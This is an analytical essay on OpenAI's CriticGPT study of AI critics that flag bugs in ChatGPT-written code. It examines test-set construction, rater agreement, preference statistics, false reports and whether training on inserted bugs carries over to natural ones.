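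Raters who did not know where the critiques came from preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues convert such preferences into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A's critique is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

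A preference rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 241 points.

CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots catch rates for five combinations of model, training and search, all between 60% and 90%. One of them, ChatGPT with only a prompt asking for a critique, also caught many more bugs than the contractors. Much of CriticGPT's lead over the contractors therefore comes from abilities the language model had before its training as a critic.

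McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why the contractors did so poorly. They think it was mainly because contractors made fewer comments than the models. Contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider these contractors representative of the experienced people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

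The higher catch rate came with more false reports. CriticGPT produced nitpicks and hallucinated bugs substantially less often than ChatGPT, but both models did so far more often than people. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. The edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false reports and nitpicks. Every program in this test set has an inserted bug, so the results do not measure how often CriticGPT would report a problem in a sound program.

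To compare the effects of critic training and model size, McAleese and colleagues also trained smaller critics, some from models with only about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At each size, they compared CriticGPT without search to prompted ChatGPT. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and CriticGPT missed fewer than ChatGPT across the range. By extending ChatGPT's trend, they estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. They call this estimate naive because it extends the trend well beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT, unlike ChatGPT, had been trained on.

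The check during tampering may also have affected the comparison. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined sets of sentence pairs that people had written to fool a particular language model. These were harder for all the models tested, but the targeted model's performance seemed to suffer most. On two of the sets, most models did about as well as chance, while the targeted model, RoBERTa-large, did markedly worse. Phang and colleagues had too few targeted models to draw a firm conclusion.

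If the same happens with code, test bugs that had to get past ChatGPT would lower ChatGPT's catch rate more than CriticGPT's and exaggerate the benefit of critic training. Bugs that had to get past an early CriticGPT would have the opposite effect. The overall bias depends on how many test bugs came from each stage of data collection. Neither kind had to get past human reviewers, so the check probably made the models' lead over contractors look smaller than it would on unfiltered bugs.

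The test bugs also came from the same process as the training bugs. CriticGPT's results on Human Inserted Bugs show that it learned the task it practised. But if the same contractors inserted bugs in both the training and test programs, some of the improvement may come from learning those contractors' habits. Geva and colleagues found a similar effect with question writers.

### Could a model recognise tampered code?

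A critic could also do well by noticing traces of editing, such as a line in a different style from the code around it. To check for obvious traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, to judge whether a program had been tampered with. The classifiers were language models that learned from pairs of good and bad programs and returned the probability that a program was good. McAleese and colleagues added a lot of other good and bad code to the training data and adjusted the mixture so that the classifiers would detect tampering as accurately as possible.

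Half the programs in the test had been tampered with, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Small classifiers performed poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. This makes it unlikely that contractors regularly left obvious clues next to their bugs, such as telltale variable names or comments, because a small model should have learned to spot them.

The result does not rule out subtler traces of editing. Larger classifiers may have done better by following the programs' logic and finding the bugs, or by detecting small differences in style, and their accuracy alone does not show which. To test this, contractors could make harmless edits to other programs. A classifier would often flag these programs too if it relied on traces of editing, but not if it found bugs.

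OpenAI also hoped to compare the classifiers with critics to measure whether models could detect bugs they couldn't explain. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap in earlier work on summaries, where models could sometimes detect a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, and they saw no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. However, the classifiers' scores did not predict very well which bugs the critics would catch. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to draw out all of the model's knowledge, and they left the gap for later research.

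The 54% figure is also some evidence against critics mainly detecting editing. A critic that relied on the same traces as the classifier should have missed most of the bugs that the classifier confidently overlooked. The critic also had to say what was wrong with the code, which a change in style would not reveal. But a critic can understand each bug it reports and still have learned to look mainly for the kinds that contractors tend to insert. A classifier that separates tampered from untampered code cannot test for that.

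## Where CriticGPT's natural bugs came from

Testing a critic on natural bugs requires programs already known to contain them. OpenAI found such programs in the rating data it had collected to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the resulting test set Human Detected Bugs.

### How OpenAI chose the programs

Each case began with ChatGPT's answer to a programming request, gathered during OpenAI's ordinary data collection. The first rater gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. OpenAI kept the cases in which the rater had described the bug well. It selected Python code the same way it had for the tampered programs, and again used only the largest code block.

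The first rater's description became the reference bug. Other raters later saw this description while comparing critiques of the same program. They did not know which person or model had written each critique.

Whether a program like ChatGPT's function `common` enters such a set depends partly on which inputs the rater happens to try. Suppose a rater runs it on the lists `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]`, sees the unsorted result, gives a low score and writes that the last line loses the sorted order. The program then qualifies. If the rater runs it on `[1, 4, 3]` and `[1, 4, 3]` instead, the result is `[1, 3, 4]`, which is correct because standard Python happens to list a small set of such low numbers in order. The rater would probably give the program a high score, which would keep it out of the set.

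The procedure favours bugs that are noticeable, serious enough to lower a score and easy to describe. A rater who noticed a bug but considered it minor might still have given the answer a decent score, and one who wrote only "this doesn't work" would not have supplied a usable description.

### Easier and less severe than inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues compared the two test sets using raters' judgments of human-written critiques. Raters judged the critiques comprehensive more often on Human Detected Bugs, but they rated the bugs that the critiques caught as more severe, on a scale from 1 to 7, on Human Inserted Bugs. The paper shows both differences as bar charts without printed values.

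McAleese and colleagues conclude that the detected bugs are easier for people to find, which is unsurprising since a person had already found each one. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because comprehensiveness concerns only clear and severe problems. A critique can miss a mild natural bug and still count as comprehensive, so part of the difference may come from how severe the bugs are rather than how easy they are to find. The share of human critiques that mention the reference bug would measure difficulty more directly.

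The difference in severity is more surprising, because OpenAI had already selected natural bugs that led to a low score. Contractors evidently tended to insert bugs that broke something more important. ChatGPT's natural bugs as a whole may be even milder than the selected ones, since the selection left out bugs that raters noticed but didn't much mind.

OpenAI also selected the bugs in the two sets in nearly opposite ways. It asked contractors to insert bugs that a model would sometimes miss, and it collected natural bugs that a person had noticed. A critic's scores on the two sets can therefore differ because of who made the bugs, how hard they are to find, or how much damage they do. OpenAI had human critiques of programs from both sets, so it could have separated some of these effects by comparing only inserted and natural bugs that people caught equally often.

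### How far raters agreed

Scores on natural bugs depend on people's judgements of critiques, which are only useful if different people reach similar ones. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on individual ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug, and clearly less on comprehensiveness, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

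They calculated these values only for Human Inserted Bugs. For natural bugs, they mainly present comprehensiveness, false reports and overall preference, so their conclusions there depend on the kinds of ratings that people agreed on less.

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on overall preference by taking pairs of critiques that two raters had both compared and counting how often the raters preferred the same one, breaking ties at random. Two raters choosing blindly would agree half the time. Agreement on this measure was much better for tampered programs with a reference bug than for ordinary low-rated answers without one. Human Detected Bugs also came with descriptions, and they write that agreement was generally better for critique comparisons with a description.

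This doesn't show how much the description helped, because the programs were different too. The ordinary low-rated answers had not been selected for well-described bugs, so their faults may have been harder to judge even with a description. A cleaner experiment would give raters the same programs with and without the description.

Some invented numbers show why agreement matters. Suppose careful raters would prefer critic A to critic B in 70% of comparisons, but each actual rater picks the wrong critique 20% of the time, at random. Two raters would then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and the measured preference for A would be

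0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

Random mistakes by raters make the better critic's advantage look smaller than it is. Mistakes that raters share are more dangerous because they can create a false difference between critics and also raise agreement among raters. For example, if most raters are impressed by confident critiques, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

A reference description reduces both problems for the bug it describes, but it also draws every rater's attention to that bug. Raters could agree that a critique is comprehensive because it covers the described bug, even though they all missed a worse one.

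### What happens when people notice only the easier bugs

Suppose ChatGPT's programs contain 100 natural bugs and raters notice 60 of them. Suppose also that a critic catches 80% of the bugs raters notice and 30% of those they miss.

| Natural bugs | Number | Critic catches | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice them | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| People miss them | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

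A test set made from the noticed bugs gives a catch rate of 80%, although the true rate is 60%. In general, the overstatement is

share of bugs that people miss × (catch rate on noticed bugs − catch rate on missed bugs),

which here is 0.4 × 50 = 20 percentage points. If the critic caught both groups equally often, there would be no overstatement. The selection is harmful only to the extent that people and the critic find the same bugs hard.

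The same selection can distort a comparison between two critics. Suppose that before training, a critic caught 42 of the 60 bugs people had noticed (70%) and 18 of the 40 they had missed (45%), and that after training it catches 48 (80%) and 12 (30%). Its test score would rise by 10 points because the test includes only noticed bugs, but the total would still be 60, and the critic would be worse at finding the bugs people need help with. With other numbers, the test could also hide a real improvement.

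Nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's bugs the raters noticed. *AACR-Bench*, a test of automatic code review by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how much people can leave out. It uses 200 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, from 50 popular repositories. The original reviewers' comments yielded 391 issues. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the models' comments, adding 1,114 valid issues. The original reviewers had therefore mentioned only about a quarter of the final list.

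These reviewers were fairly active, because Zhang and colleagues accepted only pull requests with at least three comments on specific lines. But many of the issues were not bugs, and a reviewer may have seen some of them and decided not to comment. Models proposed all the additions, which biases the longer list, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still incomplete. Still, anyone who treated the 391 original issues as the full list would have counted the other 1,114 as false reports.

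### Other ways to find natural bugs

Running tests is the most obvious way to find bugs that no reader has noticed. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model write solutions to short Python problems and counted a solution as defective if it passed the tests the model had seen but failed a larger hidden set. This gave 110 defective programs. This rule excludes programs that fail the visible tests, so Dong measured reviewers only on the harder bugs.

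Tests can also fail a program for behavior the task never specified. In 57 of the 110 programs, reviewers from the first three groups of models Dong tried reported nothing serious enough to block the code. Two models later judged that for 44 of these, the written task did not determine the answer the hidden tests expected. One of the two had also run the experiments, so their judgment was hardly independent, but a critic that misses such a bug may not have made a mistake.

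Many bugs don't make any test fail. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real Python projects. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 AI-written solutions that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. In one problem from the web framework Django, the program had to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 solutions passed even though they failed to convert other values, such as a number. A test set that identified bugs by failing tests would have labelled all 25 as correct.

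Projects' own tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the related benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task had never mentioned, while others let incomplete solutions through.

Finding bugs through their later fixes, as was done for the early neural detectors, produces a different selection again. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with 2,294 fixed issues from the original SWE-bench and looked up which pull request had last changed the lines that each fix edited. They dropped cases that a language model judged impossible to detect from the code, and cases that led to no pull request or to more than one, which left 584 bugs. Requiring a single pull request removes many faults that arose from several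 changes together, and they note that the model's judgement may have removed bugs that a person could have caught.

These bugs got past any review at the time, whereas the first rater caught each of OpenAI's. They are therefore a better sample of what reviewers miss, and the best AI reviewers found only about a third of them in Pereira and colleagues' 174 test cases. But someone still had to notice each bug eventually, which can take years. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) analyzes 125,183 fixed bugs in the Linux kernel, which lasted 2.1 years on average and 20.7 at most. Code that looks sound in a recent project history may contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

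Tracing a fix back to the change that caused the bug is also error-prone. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that scored 0.86 out of 1 on Linux kernel data, where the previous best was 0.62. In 4 of the 13 failures that the researchers examined, the agent searched only the files that the fix changed, but the bug came from a different file. In 3 others, the answer treated as correct was doubtful.

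Fresh expert review can find problems that tests and project histories miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests. After allowing for inconsistency among reviewers, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed. The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, but others because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

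METR measured the inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but rated them, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a bug unless the reviewer explains what goes wrong. Experts also miss problems, as OpenAI's contractors did when they reviewed tampered programs.

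For ChatGPT's answers, bugs found through failing tests would have been the most useful addition to Human Detected Bugs. Later fixes are seldom available because a chat answer usually has no project history. Tests could have exposed bugs in answers that raters had scored highly, and a person could then have confirmed and described each one. Comparing a critic's catch rate on these bugs with its rate on the bugs people had noticed would have given an estimate of the selection effect. McAleese and colleagues used tests to identify faulty programs only in a separate experiment with contest problems.

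### What else the set leaves out

The programs in OpenAI's evaluations were typically short, and the critic received one block of code at a time and could not open other files in a project. The set therefore provides little evidence about bugs that arise when code in two files relies on different assumptions, or when a new function conflicts with older code elsewhere. Keeping only the largest block also removes mismatches between that block and the rest of ChatGPT's answer, such as an explanation that describes something the code doesn't do.

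OpenAI's work did not cover bugs spread over many lines. Such bugs are harder for a rater to describe, so requiring a good description probably kept many of them out of the set of natural bugs.

OpenAI did not release the dataset, because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. Outside researchers therefore can't check the descriptions, look for further bugs in the programs or run a newer critic on the same cases.

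## What CriticGPT caught and what it invented on natural bugs

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of programs from Human Detected Bugs to those written by human contractors 62.8% of the time. This figure measures overall preference. In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues published no catch rate for natural bugs, but they did report how often critiques of these programs were comprehensive and how often they contained false reports.

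### Which critiques raters preferred

Raters saw four critiques of the same program side by side and scored each from 1 to 7 for quality relative to the others. The critique with the higher score counts as preferred. The rates and 69% intervals below come from McAleese and colleagues, and the last two columns are converted from them.

| Comparison on natural bugs | First one preferred | 69% interval | Rough 95% interval | Elo gap |
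|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% | 91 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% | 73 |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% | 90 |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error to either side of the estimate, because a normally distributed estimate falls within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time. The more common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it is nearly twice as wide. In the first row, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 62.8% ± 4.4 points, or roughly 58% to 67%.

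All three of the wider intervals lie above 50%, so the preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. The first two rows are too close together to show whether raters liked CriticGPT's own critiques better than those of contractors who had its help, and the results table has no direct comparison. If all comparisons were independent and none ended in a tie, the width of the first interval would correspond to about 450 comparisons and that of the last to about 250.

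To convert a preference rate *p* to an Elo gap, the formula from the Elo system can be turned around:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time, which is an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.628 ÷ 0.372), or about 91 points. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT more than 80% of the time, a gap of more than 240 points. The contractors' critiques were more often comprehensive on natural bugs and so harder to beat, which means CriticGPT's smaller lead there doesn't show that its own critiques were worse.

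### What the 63% does not measure

Raters could prefer one critic to another 63% of the time even if both caught the same bugs, if one wrote more briefly or included fewer nitpicks. Ties also make the figure harder to interpret. McAleese and colleagues count a tie as half a win and half a loss when they calculate Elo scores. If the percentages follow the same rule, a rate of 63% could mean that raters preferred CriticGPT in 63 of 100 cases, or that they preferred it in 43, preferred the contractor in 17 and scored the two equally in the other 40.

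The paper's abstract is easy to misread. In one sentence, it gives the 63% preference on natural bugs and says that models catch more bugs than contractors do, but the published catch rates behind the second claim are for inserted bugs. OpenAI's announcement said that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", although the experiment measured whether another contractor preferred their critiques. The German technology site heise online then reported, in *CriticGPT*, that people who use both models for coding "perform 60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT. The contractors were reviewing code, and the experiment did not measure a 60% improvement.

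Contractors may also have preferred CriticGPT's critiques for reasons unrelated to bugs. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on thousands of its contractors' rankings of critiques, and contractors from the same pool judged the critiques in the test. ChatGPT had learned mostly from rankings of ordinary answers. The judges did not know who had written each critique and never rated their own, but if contractors in this pool liked a certain tone or layout, CriticGPT could have learned to use it and gained an advantage on any program, even if it was no better at finding bugs.

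OpenAI attributes part of CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. That would help readers of the critiques, but it is different from finding more of ChatGPT's mistakes.

### How comprehensive the critiques were

Comprehensiveness is the closest published measure to a catch rate on natural bugs. CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques more often than ChatGPT, and contractors wrote them substantially more often with CriticGPT's help than alone. The contractors' help did not make CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. All three results also held on inserted bugs. The chart has no printed values for its bars, so the sizes of the differences cannot be compared precisely between natural and inserted bugs.

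Another chart, which plots five versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT, gives a rough idea of how often they wrote comprehensive critiques of natural bugs. Its scale runs from 45% to 70%, so even the best version failed to write one for roughly three in ten programs, although a person had already noticed the bug in each.

These percentages could be higher or lower than the catch rate. A critique can mention the reference bug but not count as comprehensive because it leaves out another severe problem, or it can miss a mild reference bug and still count as comprehensive. Raters also recorded whether critiques on this set mentioned the reference bug, but those answers, which would have shown the catch rate directly, were not published.

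### Sample comments

The paper includes some of CriticGPT's comments on code from outside the test set. The tasks come from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), an experiment in which 47 people, 33 of whom had an AI assistant, solved security-related programming problems. Nobody inserted the bugs in these samples, so they are natural too.

One task asks for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. In simplified form, ChatGPT's answer contains this check:

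```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)

if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

CriticGPT quoted the line with `startswith` and correctly warned that users could get around the check with symbolic links or similarly named directories. The path `/safedir_private/notes.txt` begins with the characters `/safedir`, so the check accepts it even though the file is in a different directory. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and `abspath` does not follow it, so a link placed inside `/safedir` could lead to any file on the computer.

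CriticGPT suggested using `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. This would stop the trick with similar names but not the one with links, so the comment is better as a description of the bug than as advice on fixing it.

The bug is realistic. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, the AI assistant frequently wrote the same kind of check. Only 12% of participants with the assistant produced a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without it. NIST's *CVE-2026-35397 Detail*, a May 2026 entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a similar mistake in Jupyter Server, a program behind many data-analysis tools. A user whose directory was called `user1` could read, change and delete files in directories `user10` to `user19`.

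CriticGPT's other comments on ChatGPT's answer were less useful. McAleese and colleagues write that CriticGPT overstated the severity of other issues in the code. One comment about how the program handles an error ends by warning of "undefined behavior or security risks".

A second sample shows what a hallucinated bug can look like. The task was to encrypt and decrypt a string, and a human participant had written the solution. Slightly shortened and with clearer variable names, the encryption half looks like this:

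```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return (ciphertext, cipher.nonce)
```

One of CriticGPT's two specific criticisms was that the function discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check whether someone has altered the message. This is a real flaw, and another participant in the security experiment made the same mistake.

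CriticGPT's other complaint, about the first line, was that the preferred name for the library pycryptodome is `Cryptodome` and that importing it as `Crypto` risks a clash with an older library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but don't specify which; it is probably this one. According to PyCryptodome's *Installation* guide, the pycryptodome package installs its code under `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate package, pycryptodomex. The participant's import was therefore correct for the library CriticGPT named.

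The comment is partly right, because the guide also warns that pycryptodome and the older library interfere with each other when both are installed. One rater might call it a hallucinated bug, another might call it a nitpick, and someone who didn't look up the library might accept it as a good catch. Comments like this may help explain why raters agreed less about false reports than about reference bugs.

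In a third sample, CriticGPT reviewed another participant's encryption code. It correctly flagged that the decrypted message comes back as raw bytes instead of the original string. It also flagged that the code would not handle non-string messages, which is true but a nitpick, because the task had specified a string.

### How often critiques contained false reports

Unassisted contractors had by far the lowest rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks on natural bugs. Contractors using CriticGPT came next, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. The order was the same on inserted bugs.

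CriticGPT improved substantially on ChatGPT, and this matters for transfer because the improvement extended to bugs unlike most of those in its training. However, McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was "still quite high". OpenAI adds that contractors sometimes made mistakes in their own ratings after seeing a hallucinated bug, so a false report can mislead people as well as waste their time.

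The rating form asked whether a critique had at least one invented problem, and a separate question did the same for nitpicks. The results are therefore shares of critiques, and they depend on how many comments each critique contains. Suppose that 10% of a critic's comments describe hallucinated bugs and that these errors are independent. The chance that a critique with *n* comments has at least one is

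1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each comment independently has a 10% chance of describing an invented problem, the chance that a critique contains at least one is 10% with one comment, 19% with two and 34% with four. A critic that writes more comments will therefore have a higher rate even if its individual comments are equally reliable. Contractors made fewer comments than the models did, which may explain part of their advantage. We can't determine how large that part is, or the precision of individual comments, from the published rates.

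They also say nothing about sound code, because every program in Human Detected Bugs contained a known bug.

### The trade-off between catching and inventing

Throughout the CriticGPT project, models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more bugs, both inserted and natural. McAleese and colleagues plotted this trade-off for natural bugs. The horizontal axis shows how often raters judged a critic's critiques more comprehensive than others of the same program, and the vertical axis shows how often they judged them freer of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Both scores come from comparisons within a group of four critiques, because people rate more consistently when they can see the alternatives. An ideal critic would be in the top right corner, and a critic that simply started writing longer critiques would tend to move down and to the right.

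CriticGPT without search wrote short, cautious critiques. It was near the top of the chart among the models but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. On inserted bugs the result was the reverse, with the same version missing far fewer bugs than ChatGPT. The two results use different measures, since one counts reference bugs and the other covers every severe problem, but they suggest that a lead on inserted bugs may not carry over to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest that CriticGPT was less comprehensive because its training made it more conservative and used less computing power than ChatGPT's.

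Search made CriticGPT more comprehensive by favouring critiques with more highlights. A larger bonus for each highlight produced more complete critiques but also more false reports. Raters compared contractors and ChatGPT with a version of CriticGPT that used search and averaged four highlights. Its advantage over ChatGPT in comprehensiveness therefore depended on search, which the ordinary ChatGPT critic did not have.

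McAleese and colleagues also tried search with ChatGPT, using the critics' reward model to choose among its critiques. This made ChatGPT more comprehensive, but its rate of false reports never got as low as CriticGPT's could. Depending on the setting, ChatGPT averaged four to seven highlights and CriticGPT two to five.

Nobody knew which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect separate human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. Trębacz and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in OpenAI's 2025 code reviewer, where written guidelines could shift the balance.

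### Contractors working with CriticGPT

In the assisted condition, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT and could change it however they liked. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

Contractors therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments. Deleting a comment can remove a hallucinated bug but cannot make a critique more complete. This fits the results on natural bugs, where the edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false reports. No search setting gave models alone the same combination of comprehensiveness and few false reports.

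Contractors missed some of CriticGPT's false reports, since they still made more with its help than without it. Some of CriticGPT's comments are hard to reject without specialist knowledge, and checking the one about pycryptodome requires reading the library's documentation. Editing also gave the critiques no clear advantage in overall preference. Raters chose the edited critiques over unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, and chose CriticGPT's unedited critiques over unassisted ones 62.8% of the time. Either raters gave little weight to the removal of false reports, or the editing made the critiques worse in some other way.

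A more complete critique is useful for training only if it helps people judge the code correctly. McAleese and colleagues tested this in their experiment with contest problems, where they already knew from a test suite which solutions were right. They asked ChatGPT for solutions to each difficult problem until they had one that passed and one that failed. Contractors then saw both solutions, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code.

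The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critic could not spot the bugs they needed help finding. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had many attempts at each solution while the critic wrote only one critique of it. They also used an early critic without search, so the final CriticGPT might have done better.

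Even so, the failing solutions contained natural bugs that tests had exposed, whereas an unaided reviewer had already noticed every bug in the main test set.

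## How much of CriticGPT's result is transfer

CriticGPT's good ratings on natural bugs are evidence of transfer only if they result from training on inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and with other critics trained without the programs containing inserted bugs. Both results favour transfer, but in each comparison the models also differed in other ways.

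### A ChatGPT with similar training

Most of the paper's comparisons are between CriticGPT and the production version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with far more data and computing power than its research models. That extra training may have hidden some of the benefit of critic training. For a closer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another ChatGPT and its reward model on part of the usual ChatGPT data, with settings and a training time similar to CriticGPT's. This ChatGPT and CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model and received the same critique prompt.

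Training produces many intermediate versions of a model. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" compared CriticGPT with the version of ChatGPT that caught the most inserted bugs on a validation set. This gave ChatGPT a good chance on inserted bugs, but another version might have done better on natural ones.

On Human Detected Bugs, CriticGPT without search had both higher precision and higher recall than this ChatGPT. The paper uses "precision" loosely for ratings of freedom from false reports and "recall" for ratings of comprehensiveness, and it shows the results only as points on a chart. Still, simply writing more cannot explain the lead, because it would have raised recall but lowered precision. Search cannot explain it either, because neither model used it.

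CriticGPT's advantage might come from practice at critiquing, though. It had learned from contractors' rankings of critiques, while the comparison ChatGPT had learned from rankings of ordinary answers. Even critiques of unmodified code could have taught CriticGPT what contractors consider a nitpick. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of all the critique data, of which tampered programs made up a little over half. McAleese and colleagues draw a similarly broad conclusion, that their data produced a better code critic than typical ChatGPT data did, including on natural bugs.

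### Training without tampered programs

The CriticGPT paper also tested whether practice alone was enough by training critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics "severely under-performed" on both inserted and natural bugs. The result on inserted bugs is unsurprising, since they had never practised on them. The result on natural bugs is the paper's best evidence of transfer, because critics trained entirely on ChatGPT's unedited code did much worse on ChatGPT's own bugs than critics whose training included contractors' edits.

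However, GPT-4 assigned the scores in place of human raters, and McAleese and colleagues published no numbers. A model can fairly easily check whether a critique mentions a described bug, because it only has to compare two texts. Judging whether a critique is comprehensive is harder, because GPT-4 would have to notice what the critique left out, and it might overlook the same bugs as critics built from GPT-4. This problem would probably affect both kinds of critic, so it is unlikely to explain a severe difference, but it makes the size of the difference uncertain.

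Leaving out the tampered programs also removed over half of the critiques, though a larger collection of unmodified code might have made up for some of that loss. It removed all the human-written critiques, because contractors wrote those only for programs they had tampered with, and it removed the reference descriptions.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the missing descriptions hurt performance. Raters agreed less without a description, so the reward model learned from less reliable rankings. If they are right, the bugs contractors inserted helped largely because they came with descriptions, and natural bugs described equally well might have helped as much or more.

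OpenAI's later experience makes this plausible. Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate a newer code reviewer, and even these engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz herself thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

Training on natural errors with poor labels can even be worse than no training. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes critics that judge the next action, such as a click, of an agent operating a computer. One critic trained on 50,000 errors constructed by rule, and another on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o judged wrong. Both also trained on the same 50,000 correct actions. The test used 738 actions that a model proposed and people labelled.

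| Training | Correct judgements on the test (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.27 |
| Errors picked out by GPT-4o | 55.42 |
| Errors constructed by rule | 60.03 |

The paper attributes the poor result with GPT-4o's selection to wrong labels. The gain from constructed errors was only about 13 actions out of 738, so it could easily be chance. The comparison is better evidence that wrong labels do harm than that constructed errors help.

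### Error types the critic stopped reporting

CriticGPT without search missed far fewer inserted bugs than the production ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on natural ones. Its shorter training was probably part of the reason, because it did better on both kinds of bug than the version of ChatGPT with similar training. But McAleese and colleagues also observed that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. They do not list these types.

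A simple calculation shows how training could have this effect. Suppose that a critic sees signs of a certain kind of error, such as a forgotten special case, and that the signs point to a real bug with probability *p*. If a correct comment earns a reward *g* and a false one costs *l*, the expected reward for commenting is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). With *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. If contractors rarely insert this kind of bug, *p* might be 2% in tampered programs, and commenting would lose 0.078 on average. In ChatGPT's unedited programs *p* might be 15%, and the same comment would gain 0.065. A critic trained on the tampered programs would learn to keep quiet about a problem that its users would want to hear about.

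CriticGPT's reward applied to whole critiques, so its incentives were less simple than those in the example. But the example shows that training on inserted bugs can make a critic worse at catching some natural bugs and better at catching others, so any overall transfer is the sum of these gains and losses.

The paper does not show how much CriticGPT's performance drops from inserted bugs to natural ones. Its chart of five versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT plots the catch rate (CBI) on inserted bugs against the share of comprehensive critiques on natural ones. These are different measures, so subtracting one from the other would not give the size of the drop.

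The chart is more useful for comparing versions. Every other version beat the less-trained ChatGPT on both measures, and search generally improved both, even when ChatGPT wrote the critiques. The search used the critics' reward model, so this suggests that what the reward model learned from tampered programs also helped somewhat with natural bugs. But search also made critiques longer, and longer critiques tend to be more comprehensive anyway.

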